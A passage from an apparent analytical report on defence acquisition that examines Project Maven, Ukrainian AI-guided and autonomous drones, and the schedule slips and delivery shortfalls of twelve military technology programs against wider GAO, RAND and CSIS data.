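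The same problem returned in 2026 with Anthropic, whose Claude model handled language tasks in Maven's software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Losing a supplier hasn't stopped Maven in either case, but an army that relies on commercial AI can lose a component for reasons unrelated to its performance.

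### From drone video to targeting

At first, Maven's detections appeared in whatever program an analyst already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organizations on a dedicated program, and the data company Palantir's version won out. It became the Maven Smart System, which now combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. A user can click on a detected object and see a list of aircraft or launchers that could hit it, ranked by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then picks one and orders the strike.

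The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose units deploy at short notice, did much to turn Maven into a targeting system. In the summer of 2020, an algorithm scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a mobile rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

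The corps continued this work in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of corps headquarters and now runs three times a year, according to the Department of War. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how soldiers start with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets, each time practicing the full process of finding a target, checking that it is lawful, assigning it to a unit and firing. Developers work beside them and revise the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. The contracts set goals instead of fixed requirements, and at times two companies competed on the same task. Some companies worked at a loss or before they had a contract, so the official cost understates what it took to build the system.

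Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an advocacy group, says the time needed to pass targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute. These are large gains in speed and staffing, but practice targets don't hide or sit next to schools, as real ones can. The public accounts also don't say how many targets the soldiers missed or got wrong.

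Accuracy was still uneven. According to figures made public in early 2024, soldiers in the corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. The number of images behind these figures doesn't seem to be public. The figures can't be compared directly with the 80 percent of 2017, which came from one location after a week of tuning. Probasco found that soldiers had noticed the effect of the weather and worked with developers to reduce it. They also sensibly switched algorithms off when accuracy fell, which was possible only because people were still doing the work.

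The system's first sustained use in a war came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By that May, after some technical trouble, the corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days, with a record of 267.

### A hundred thousand users

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Like the $22 billion for IVAS, this is a maximum,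 so actual spending could be lower.

The number of Maven users rose from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who gave the last two figures and linked the growth to the war with Iran. By March 2026 every combatant command used the system, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

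Counts of Maven users can include people who don't use its AI to find targets. The Marine Corps, for example, has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, so a Marine who files a routine report can count as a user. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that 5,500 Marines, about 3 percent of the active-duty force, used the system in the month before an August 2026 training summit. An agreement that took effect on October 1 opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves.

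Maven's official status lagged far behind its use. In 2023, part of the original project became a program of record, a formal program with its own line in the budget. The Maven Smart System still had no such status in March 2026, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record by the end of September. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced whether it met that deadline.

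A system traditionally gets its baseline and tests before troops depend on it, but Maven largely reversed that order. In *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven would not have grown so fast if it had become a formal program earlier. She said its lack of formal status was also why the services had no formal training for it.

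### First, dependable and wide use

| Milestone | Date | Time since the April 2017 order |
|---|---|---|
| First use on real missions | December 2017 | 7 months |
| More than 60 sites | 2018 | 8 to 20 months |
| Frequent use by a corps supporting a war | May 2022 | 5 years 1 month |
| More than 20,000 users | May 2025 | 8 years 1 month |
| More than 100,000 users | September 2026 | 9 years 5 months |

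May 2022 is the best available date for dependable use, because a headquarters was then relying on the system for important work. It is a lenient choice, since the algorithms still struggled in snow. May 2025 is a reasonable date for wide use, though 2018 could be argued for if the measure is the number of sites.

Only the first row can have a proper slip ratio, because the Pentagon set no date or quantity for the others. The closest thing to a date for a mature system is Cukor's 2017 remark that the data, computers, algorithms and users had to come together over the next 36 months, or by about mid-2020. If he had in mind the corps's work for Ukraine, the slip ratio is about 1.6, much closer to those for FÉLIN and Land Warrior. A forecaster who saw the December 2017 success and expected dependable use a year later would have been more than three years early.

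### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The 2026 war with Iran is Maven's largest test so far. Pentagon officials say that Maven helped American forces strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. These numbers are good evidence that commanders used the system at scale, but not that it was accurate, because they include every target struck, whether or not it was the right thing to hit. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school and killed more than 165 people. A preliminary investigation blamed outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon was still examining whether Maven had played any part, according to the introduction to an interview with Manson preserved by Stealth Edit Watch, a site that tracks changes to published pages.

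Maven is a good precedent for other software that helps people at a desk make decisions, such as the Army's new command software, but a much weaker one for weapons that choose their own targets. An algorithm that is right 60 percent of the time can help an analyst who checks its suggestions, but in a weapon with no analyst, its errors could become strikes on the wrong thing. Such a weapon may also have to recognize targets with a small onboard computer while an enemy jams its radio. In 2017 Maven's algorithms ran on computers on the ground, and Shanahan described putting them on the drones as a later goal.

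People still approve the targets in Maven, but they may be checking less carefully as the system gets faster. Army leaders want a corps to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its work for Ukraine, told her that all of this will eventually be automated. The algorithms will first need to be reliable without human checks, and the Pentagon has published no test of Maven under those conditions.

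## AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Most of the programs described so far belonged to armies that could wait for new equipment. An army fighting for its country's survival buys whatever works and skips much of the paperwork, so the delays of Land Warrior or IVAS may be a poor guide to how fast it can field new technology. Ukraine is the best test of this objection. Since 2023, Ukrainian companies have been adding AI guidance to first-person-view (FPV) drones while Russia tries to jam them.

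The war sped up drone deployment, but unevenly. Ukraine bought thousands of drones in 2023 and received three million in 2025. AI guidance for the last few hundred meters of a drone's flight took two to three years to come into wide use, longer than some of its makers expected. Drones that find and choose their own targets were still experimental in 2026.

### How terminal guidance works

An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot until impact. That link often fails near the target, because soldiers now put jammers in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, and because terrain can block the signal. With terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, software on the drone steers it over the last stretch.

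1. The pilot flies the drone toward the target by video, as usual.
2. While the link still works, he selects an object on his screen, such as a truck or a bunker.
3. A small computer on the drone stores the object's appearance and keeps finding it in the video.
4. The software steers the drone into the object, even if the link goes dead.

The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the drones' target tracking to the focus tracking in a good camera. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels, so they can lose a truck that drives into shadow. Newer ones use a neural network that recognizes the truck itself. A speaker at a CSIS event, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, explained that the equipment is a module, sometimes with its own camera, that a manufacturer attaches to an existing drone. One widely used Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, takes over for the final 400 to 500 meters, according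 to RBC-Ukraine.

A person still picks the target. If he picks the wrong truck, the drone will faithfully hit the wrong truck.

### From first trials to regular supply

Russia was first to use the feature at the front, on its Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, but it worked badly. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Breaking Defense reported early in 2024 that neither side's AI drones had made a measurable difference after more than four months of trials at the front, and that the Russians had apparently switched off the Lancet's guidance.

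Ukrainian forces demonstrated their own version in March 2024. That November the government ordered a first batch of 3,000 drones with machine vision, according to *Forbes* (2025), Euromaidan Press's summary of an article in that magazine. It quotes Oleksii Babenko, who runs the manufacturer Vyriy Drone, as saying, "Machine vision isn't developing as fast as we'd expected." *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year.

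In May 2025 a Ukrainian developer who had tested AI-guided drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw". His drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognize anything at 500 meters. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Both had turned instead to drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which no jammer can block, though guiding weapons by wire is decades old. The armies had found a quick answer to jamming, but a forecaster who expected it to be AI would have been too early.

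AI guidance spread after that. Vyriy began selling an FPV drone with the TFL-1 for $448. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the module, predicted that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet. By autumn 2025 the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as last-mile targeting. In November a pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometers away without AI (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

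No one seems to have published a count of equipped drones since the 2024 figure of 10,000, so Azhnyuk's prediction can't be scored. "Standard issue" is a reporter's impression, from only a few months after the Institute for the Study of War had found no use at scale. If wide use began between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, it took two to three years from the start of serious work in mid-2023. That is much faster than Project Maven, which took five years to reach dependable use, or FÉLIN, which took nearly seven to reach its first regiment. But The Fourth Law's engineers were adding a part to a drone that already flew, while France was building a whole soldier system.

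### What the hit rates are worth

| Who gave the figure | Without AI | With AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Prediction |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers |
| Azhnyuk, autumn 2025 | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade |
| Trial of the TFL-1, reported 2025 | Not given | 10 hits in 10 launches | One unit's first test |

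The official in the first row spoke to Reuters, and the Christian Science Monitor repeated the figures. The number 80 was therefore published as a prediction months before anyone reported it as a result. It could still be true, but the rows are less independent than they look because CSIS interviewed manufacturers, among others. The ten-launch trial is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a drone that hits 75 percent of the time would still score ten out of ten in about one in 18 such trials.

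The bigger problem is that the hit rate depends on what counts as a launch and what counts as a hit. Russia puts many of its jammers along the front line rather than beside the target, so some drones never get close enough for the pilot to lock on. A hit rate that counted only drones that locked on would look excellent but leave out those lost on the way. CSIS also notes that the guidance isn't very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

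Official totals allow a crude check. The Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports 819,737 successful strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, all confirmed on video. Ukraine's forces received about 3 million FPV drones that year, or roughly four for every confirmed strike. Bombers made some of the strikes, and some of the FPVs were still in storage or went to training, so this ratio is not a hit rate either, but it suggests that 80 percent was far from typical across the whole force.

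The module could still be worth buying, since it costs only about $70. If Vyriy's $448 drone includes it, the same drone without it would cost about $378, and the module would pay for itself by raising a hit rate of 20 percent to 24 percent. An army can reasonably buy at that price on poor evidence. Doing so was riskier with IVAS, which cost tens of thousands of dollars a headset.

### Four and a half million drones

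In March 2025 Ukraine's defense ministry announced that it would buy 4.5 million FPV drones that year for more than 110 billion hryvnias, or $2.6 billion, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). That is about $580 a drone. In December the Ministry of Defence (2025) reported that a record 3 million had been received.

The delivered fraction is therefore about 0.67, measured against the first promise. The ministry announced purchases and later reported deliveries, so some drones it ordered in 2025 may have arrived in 2026. Still, the army got two-thirds of the official target for a weapon it badly wanted in the middle of a war. Replicator fell further short, at least by its last public count.

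The growth in drone supply is more impressive than the shortfall. The ministry bought only thousands of drones in 2023, according to its statement *Glib Kanievskyi*, named after the procurement official it quotes. The 3 million delivered in 2025 were almost 2.5 times the 2024 total.

Money and contracting probably limited the supply of FPV drones more than factory capacity did. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the industry's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, well over twice what the army received, though that figure may assume a supply of parts that didn't exist. Units were short throughout. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, cited estimates in October 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. In June 2026 the defense ministry began guaranteeing each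 unit a minimum monthly supply (Kostenko, *Міноборони запроваджує нову програму забезпечення військових дронами*, 2026).

In the first half of 2026 the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $8 billion), twice the total for the same months of 2025, according to the ministry's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that in August 2026 President Zelensky called for 1,000 long-range drones a day against targets in Russia, up from just over 300.

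### Why it went fast

Ukraine started with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which hobbyists had built for racing from cheap parts that were easy to find. Developers kept the AI cheap too. They train small models on small sets of images so that the models run on inexpensive chips, and they borrow heavily from free image-recognition software such as YOLOv8. By OSW's count, 41 new companies appeared in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, which removes much of the training problem that still slows American units.

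When a drone failed, Ukraine's army lost a few hundred dollars and missed a target, so it could buy the 2024 batches while the guidance was still unreliable and let soldiers at the front find the faults. The developers could send a software fix in minutes. Russian jamming made their work urgent, because drones that couldn't cope with it became useless.

Ukraine's surge in FPV drones in 2025 came mostly from its central procurement agency, which had a large budget. Accounts of Ukraine's success give much of the credit to direct buying by units, which was small until recently. Through DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that opened in July 2025, a brigade chooses its own drones and the agency handles the contract, payment and delivery. Of the 3 million FPV drones of 2025, the marketplace supplied about 200,000 and the agency 2.4 million, mostly under direct contracts with manufacturers,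 according to ArmyInform's *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will* (2025).

That buyer began signing contracts for any drone that met a technical specification, instead of for a named model, which let more companies compete, according to Ukrinform's *One million FPV drones delivered to Ukrainian army this year* (2025). Rozouvan's *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* (2026) describes how units also earn points for successful strikes and can spend them on equipment. The marketplace has since become important, and Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) reports that drones already in stock now reach units in nine days. That figure covers only delivery from warehouse to brigade, but in the American programs that step alone has often taken months.

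### What the speed cost

Equipment bought this way goes out of date quickly. In 2022 a typical FPV drone had 7-inch propellers, and by 2024 and 2025 some had 13-inch ones, because each new countermeasure or task added equipment to carry. The AI also goes out of date, because Russian units change their camouflage and decoys. Its accuracy falls unless developers keep retraining it on new video. By October 2025, opponents were working on ways to stop even the fiber-optic drone, the success of 2024, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. A stockpile of a million drones may be much less useful after a year in a warehouse.

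Quality also varies, even among well-known suppliers. Ukrainian soldiers told the German broadcaster DW that they had found several shortcomings in the HX-2, an AI-enabled attack drone made by the German company Helsing, but would not describe them in public. The crew also had trouble connecting the drone to its ground station. Helsing replied that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge their performance in war, and did not answer a question about the hit rate. Fast buying also created opportunities for corruption. In March 2026 the ministry, following the advice of Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP (2026), ordered that drone requests be based on battlefield data and proven results.

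The order implies that earlier requests often hadn't. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who has studied the industry, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing drove much of the talk about AI. Companies compete for the same contracts, and the label "AI-enabled" helps them sell their products. Units that earn points for strikes also have a reason to overcount them, although the video requirement limits how much they can do so.

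### Drones that choose their own targets

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Terminal guidance does not meet this definition because the pilot selects the target. CSIS found in March 2025 that no weapon that met the definition was present on the battlefield and that people still made the decision to strike.

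The first reports of greater autonomy came two months later. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly detected, classified and selected targets with no operator approving the strike. Russia was said to be launching 30 to 50 a day as a test. The same month, a Ukrainian startup announced a "mothership" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometers and find targets for them. The Institute for the Study of War could not tell how autonomous or effective either system was.

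The best evidence so far comes from a strike on July 6, 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think nobody was steering it. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for a control link, and this drone's group of about six sent no radio signals. Each wreck held an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the fatal drone was unencrypted, so the investigators could read which kinds of object its software was trained to attack.

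An operator apparently sent the drone to the gas station, where its software was supposed to pick out the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. Bondar called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

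Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. The missing antennas are strong evidence that no one controlled the drones at the end of their flights, but the claim that the software chose the target rests on the investigators' reading of its code. Even by their account, a person had chosen the place and the software chose only the object within it, which is a much easier problem than searching a battlefield.

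According to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine has tested drones in Crimea that select targets independently, with no reported deaths. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt that can pick one target out of a whole base and strike it with or without a pilot. Neither account gives numbers or error rates. In November 2026, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, cited Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian cruise missiles that can also search for and choose targets.

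Recognizing targets remains the hard part. Bondar said in 2025 that the software could tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Part of the reason is that most of the video Ukraine has collected for training is of poor quality because it was shot on cheap cameras. Azhnyuk, who has a commercial incentive to be optimistic, thought full autonomy was feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was a different challenge. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, gave a much shorter timeline in Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), warning that autonomous weapons would transform the battlefield by 2027.

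## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Ukraine's army received two-thirds of the attack drones its government had promised for 2025, while the US Army issued none of the IVAS headsets it bought. The table lists these and the other programs by starting date. It has twelve rows because it separates TALOS from the XM25, the Robotic Combat Vehicle from the earlier robots, Drone Dominance from Replicator, and Ukraine's drone purchases from its work on AI guidance. A dash marks a missing value.

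| Program | Start | First date announced | What happened | Slip ratio | Delivered fraction | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land Warrior | January 1996 | Fielding, September 2000 | First combat use, May 2007, after cancellation | 2.4 | 0 | Parts that failed in the field or did not work together |
| Future Combat Systems robots | May 2003 | One-third of combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 | Cancelled, 2009 | — | 0 | Conflicting vehicle requirements |
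| FÉLIN | March 2004 | First regiment, September 2007 | November 2010 | 1.9 | 0 | Too little time for development and testing |
| XM25 | May 2008 | Production decision, late 2011 | Terminated, July 2018 | More than 2.5 | 0 | Malfunctions, then undelivered prototypes |
| TALOS | 2013 | Prototype, 2018 | Suit dropped, early 2019 | — | — | Weight, power and movement |
| Project Maven | April 2017 | First use, end of 2017 | December 2017 | 0.9 | — | On time: narrow task, existing video |
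| IVAS | November 2018 | Fiscal 2021 | Work stopped, April 2025 | More than 2.2 | 0 | Poor night vision and discomfort |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle | January 2020 | First unit, fiscal 2028 | Cancelled, 2025 | — | 0 | Price and budget cuts |
| Ukraine's AI terminal guidance | Mid-2023 | — | Wide use, late 2025 to mid-2026 | — | — | Unreliable target tracking |
| Replicator | August 2023 | Thousands by August 2025 | Hundreds by June 2025 | — | Below 0.5 | Disputed: unfinished designs, late money |
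| Ukraine's FPV drones | March 2025 | 4.5 million in 2025 | 3 million | — | 0.67 | Money and contracting |
| Drone Dominance, first phase | March 2026 | 30,000 by about July 2026 | 13,440 by late August | — | Below 0.45 | Shortage of parts |

Only five of the twelve rows have a slip ratio, and two of those are minimums because the XM25 and IVAS never arrived. Both minimums are above FÉLIN's 1.9, so the median lies between 2.2 and 2.4 whatever their true values are. The median is rough because the ratios refer to different milestones, such as a production decision for the XM25, a first regiment for FÉLIN and a trial at one site for Maven.

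The delivered fractions have a different weakness, because a zero at the deadline can mean either that a program is late or that it will never deliver. FÉLIN scores zero, the same as the XM25, because no French soldier had it when the whole infantry was due to be equipped. France later issued up to 82 percent of the sets, while the U.S. Army issued no XM25s. Distinguishing a late program from a failed one requires a second count some years after the deadline.

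All three fractions above zero are for small drones that troops mostly use up. Companies were already making most of these drones, and troops did not have to wear them.

### How the causes work together

Weight and power were problems for everything a soldier wore or carried, from Land Warrior's batteries to the IVAS helmet's display, but they were the main obstacle only for TALOS. In the other programs, the weight came mostly from additions such as the extra computers, cables or sensors that designers needed to connect the parts.

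Integration is the most common technical problem in the table, partly because the number of possible faults between parts grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere with each other. The seven main parts of TALOS make 21 pairs, the 15 critical technologies of IVAS make 105, and the 44 of Future Combat Systems make 946. Most of those pairs never interact, so the figures are upper limits. Engineers can't find many of the faults until they have built the whole system, so planners who set a schedule as tight as FÉLIN's are assuming that few will turn up.

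Requirements often change because a program is delayed. A ten-year program will outlast the tenures of several generals and perhaps a war. The Army decided to tie Land Warrior to Future Combat Systems after the original fielding date had passed, and roadside bombs showed that the new vehicles' armor was too thin while engineers were still designing them. France kept its requirements for FÉLIN steady and finished the program.

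The wider evidence suggests that money affects quantity more than speed, even though most cancellations take the form of a budget decision. *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer 2020), a CSIS study of more than 200 large programs and parts of programs, found that those begun while the defense budget was rising took on average 9.6 months longer to reach initial operational capability (IOC) than those begun while it was falling, though the difference was not statistically significant. Dwyer adds that budgets may matter more for production rates, which the study did not measure. The cases in the table fit this pattern. More money would have bought Ukraine more drones, because it had working drones and factories with spare capacity, but it would not have made an IVAS headset comfortable.

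Buying before testing did the most damage to IVAS. In 2024 Ukraine also bought its first AI-guided drones before testing them, but it was right to, because they were cheap and the next batch could be changed. The harm from buying early depends on the price of a mistake and how fast the maker can correct it.

Soldiers or analysts disliked early versions of Land Warrior, IVAS and Maven, all with good reason. Their rejection did Maven little harm because its team could revise the algorithms within days. Land Warrior's engineers eventually won over their battalion, but too late to save the program.

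### If the algorithms were perfect

Even if every one of these programs had started with software that never misidentified an object or got lost, eight of the twelve rows would look about the same. Land Warrior's computer would still have leaked, the XM25 would still have fed two rounds at once, and the Drone Dominance companies would still be short of motors. The Future Combat Systems robots would still have been canceled along with the crewed vehicles, however well they drove.

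It is less certain whether better software would have helped IVAS and the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Better image processing might have reduced the lag in the headset's picture, but not the weight on the helmet. Better driving software might have made the robot's price easier to justify.

Only Maven and Ukraine's terminal guidance were held back mainly by the AI itself. Maven took five years to reach dependable use, and much of that time went into making recognition work in new places and bad weather. Ukrainian developers spent about as long on moving targets and poor cameras as on everything else. Both efforts are recent and among the faster ones in the table.

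Most of the older programs did not need difficult AI, so they could hardly have failed because of it. The two that did need it kept a person in the loop to choose the target, so the software did not have to do the hardest job, telling a soldier from a civilian. None of the twelve programs reached the point where the only thing missing was an algorithm that could be trusted to make that distinction. The table therefore does not measure how long that step takes, and it does not show that AI is the easy part.

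AI also changes the other causes. A drone that can finish its attack without a radio link depends on one less network. But the computer that makes this possible needs power and gives off heat, which matters much more for a soldier who walks for three days than for a drone that flies for minutes.

### Famous failures and ordinary programs

These programs are well documented largely because they went wrong. Auditors return to troubled programs and journalists follow the auditors, while a sight that arrives on time gets little coverage. The resulting sample is skewed toward failures, and War on the Rocks's *Top 10 Failed Defense Programs of the RMA Era* is an extreme example. (RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs", the idea that new technology was transforming war.) The article lists ten programs that together spent nearly $53 billion and deployed nothing, with Future Combat Systems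 first, and blames excessive requirements for much of the waste. That may be right, but a list of only failures can't show how many successful programs also had excessive requirements.

RAND's *Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015) examined six Air Force programs whose costs had soared and found that the Pentagon had approved development too early and structured the programs badly. A later RAND study, *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* (Lorell, Payne and Mehta, 2017), compared the six with four programs whose costs had grown little and found that the six were also larger and more complex. The first study could not have established this on its own because it had no low-growth programs for comparison.

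The widest comparison for the cases here is with the Pentagon's largest programs. GAO's 2026 average of just over 12 years covers the whole time from program start to initial operational capability (IOC), though people often quote it as a delay. A submarine planned for 12 years and finished in 12 would have a slip ratio of 1.0. The average also combines actual times with forecasts. According to GAO, the 43 programs that have reached IOC took 132 months on average, or 11 years, while 17 that have not expect to take 149 months.

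In Dwyer's study, the average program took 6.9 years and ran 31.3 percent longer than planned, a slip ratio of about 1.3. The median program ran 15.4 percent longer, a ratio of about 1.15. A small number of very late programs raise the average, and Dwyer warns reformers against treating them as typical. The durations are much shorter than GAO's, partly because the study counts upgrades and variants separately and measures some of them from the start of production.

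*Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023) compares 120 programs begun between the 1970s and the 2010s and finds similar delays. It divides the delay by the time a program actually took, not the time planned, so its figures must be converted to slip ratios before they can be compared with the others. If a share *g* of the actual time was delay, the plan covered the remaining 1 − *g*, so the slip ratio is 1/(1 − *g*).

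| Decade of program start | Programs | Median share of actual time that was delay | Equivalent slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 12 | 24% | 1.32 |
| 1980s | 21 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 1990s | 27 | 21% | 1.27 |
| 2000s | 35 | 21% | 1.27 |
| 2010s | 25 | 8% | 1.09 |

The apparent improvement in the last row may not hold, because nearly all of the programs from the 2010s were still running and could slip later. The differences between decades were not statistically significant. The typical delay seems to have changed little despite fifty years of reforms.

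A typical large program has a slip ratio of 1.1 to 1.3, while the median of the cases here is above 2. Some of that difference comes from selection, and some from the programs that the large studies leave out. Jones and colleagues excluded 26 terminated programs from the 409 in their source, and 74 more had no usable IOC date. Half of the twelve efforts in the first table ended without reaching their users as planned. Adding the terminated programs back would make the wider record look worse.

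The rest of the difference may be real. Many large programs are new versions of an aircraft or missile that already works, whereas Land Warrior, IVAS and TALOS were attempts to build something no army had. Outcomes for a new kind of soldier equipment will probably be worse than in the large studies but better than in the famous cases.

### Why programs slip

A short planned schedule is, on its own, a weak warning sign. Dwyer compared each program's planned duration with the average for the same type of equipment. The resulting equation predicts about 26 percent growth for a plan 10 percent shorter than average and about 25 percent for a plan of exactly average length, so the shorter plan adds only between one and two percentage points. The equation also explains only about 3 percent of the variation between programs. *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, an older RAND study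 by Drezner and Smith (1990), also found no strong link between the length of a plan and its outcome. Optimism may still matter, since a program can be optimistic about its technology while its schedule looks ordinary.

Central oversight is more clearly associated with speed, contrary to what reformers usually assume. In Dwyer's data, programs that started when the Pentagon's central staff had more control reached IOC 15.6 months sooner, on average, than those that started when the services had more. This is a correlation, and much else changed between those periods. Still, it is consistent with Land Warrior and the XM25, which both spent years in the lowest tier of oversight. It also raises doubts about the current reforms, which give more authority to the services' portfolio executives.

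Programs can also get faster while falling further behind their plans. Department of Defense figures show that the median time to IOC fell from 7.6 years in data reported in 2016 to 6.8, but delay against plans increased because the plans had become more aggressive. A program that takes 6.8 years has a slip ratio of 1.13 if it was planned to take six years and 1.36 if it was planned to take five. Forecasters should therefore not take faster programs as a sign that the Pentagon's dates have become more reliable.

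Cost overruns have followed a slightly different pattern from delays. According to a RAND brief reposted by DefenceTalk, completed programs cost on average 46 percent more than estimated when the Pentagon approved development, with no discernible trend over time. Jones and colleagues agree that programs keep overrunning but found that the spread of the overruns has narrowed greatly since the 1970s. Cost estimates may therefore have improved while schedule estimates have not. As with delays, a few programs account for much of the total. Leonard and Wallace (2014), in *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth Is Driven by Three*, attribute most of the Air Force's cost growth to three space programs and the F-35A fighter.

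### Results from the fast track

The middle tier of acquisition was supposed to break this pattern by limiting programs to five years. That is a demanding limit for a large program. Of the 120 programs in Jones and colleagues' data, 97 took longer than five years to get from development approval to initial operational capability.

GAO found that 18 of the 40 large programs that entered the fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Some of it was at level 3 or 4 on the nine-level readiness scale, where engineers have shown that an idea works in a laboratory. More troubling, 11 programs have started since 2018 without identifying which of their technologies were critical. The Army took seven years to produce that list for its XM30 infantry vehicle, and two of the 16 technologies on it were still immature.

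The F-15EX fighter entered the fast track with all its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1970s, so its success reflects the choice of product as much as the route. GAO gives no success rate for the programs that began with mature technology, which would be the best test of its argument. The recommendation is still sensible, and the Pentagon agreed to it.

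A closer example for autonomous systems is Orca, the Navy's large robot submarine, which is not on the fast track. Like a crewed submarine, it has to be built before it can be deployed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the program began in 2017 and delivered its first prototype in September 2025. The other four are due in January 2027, more than a year later than the date GAO had reported the year before.

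### OCX and the speed of software

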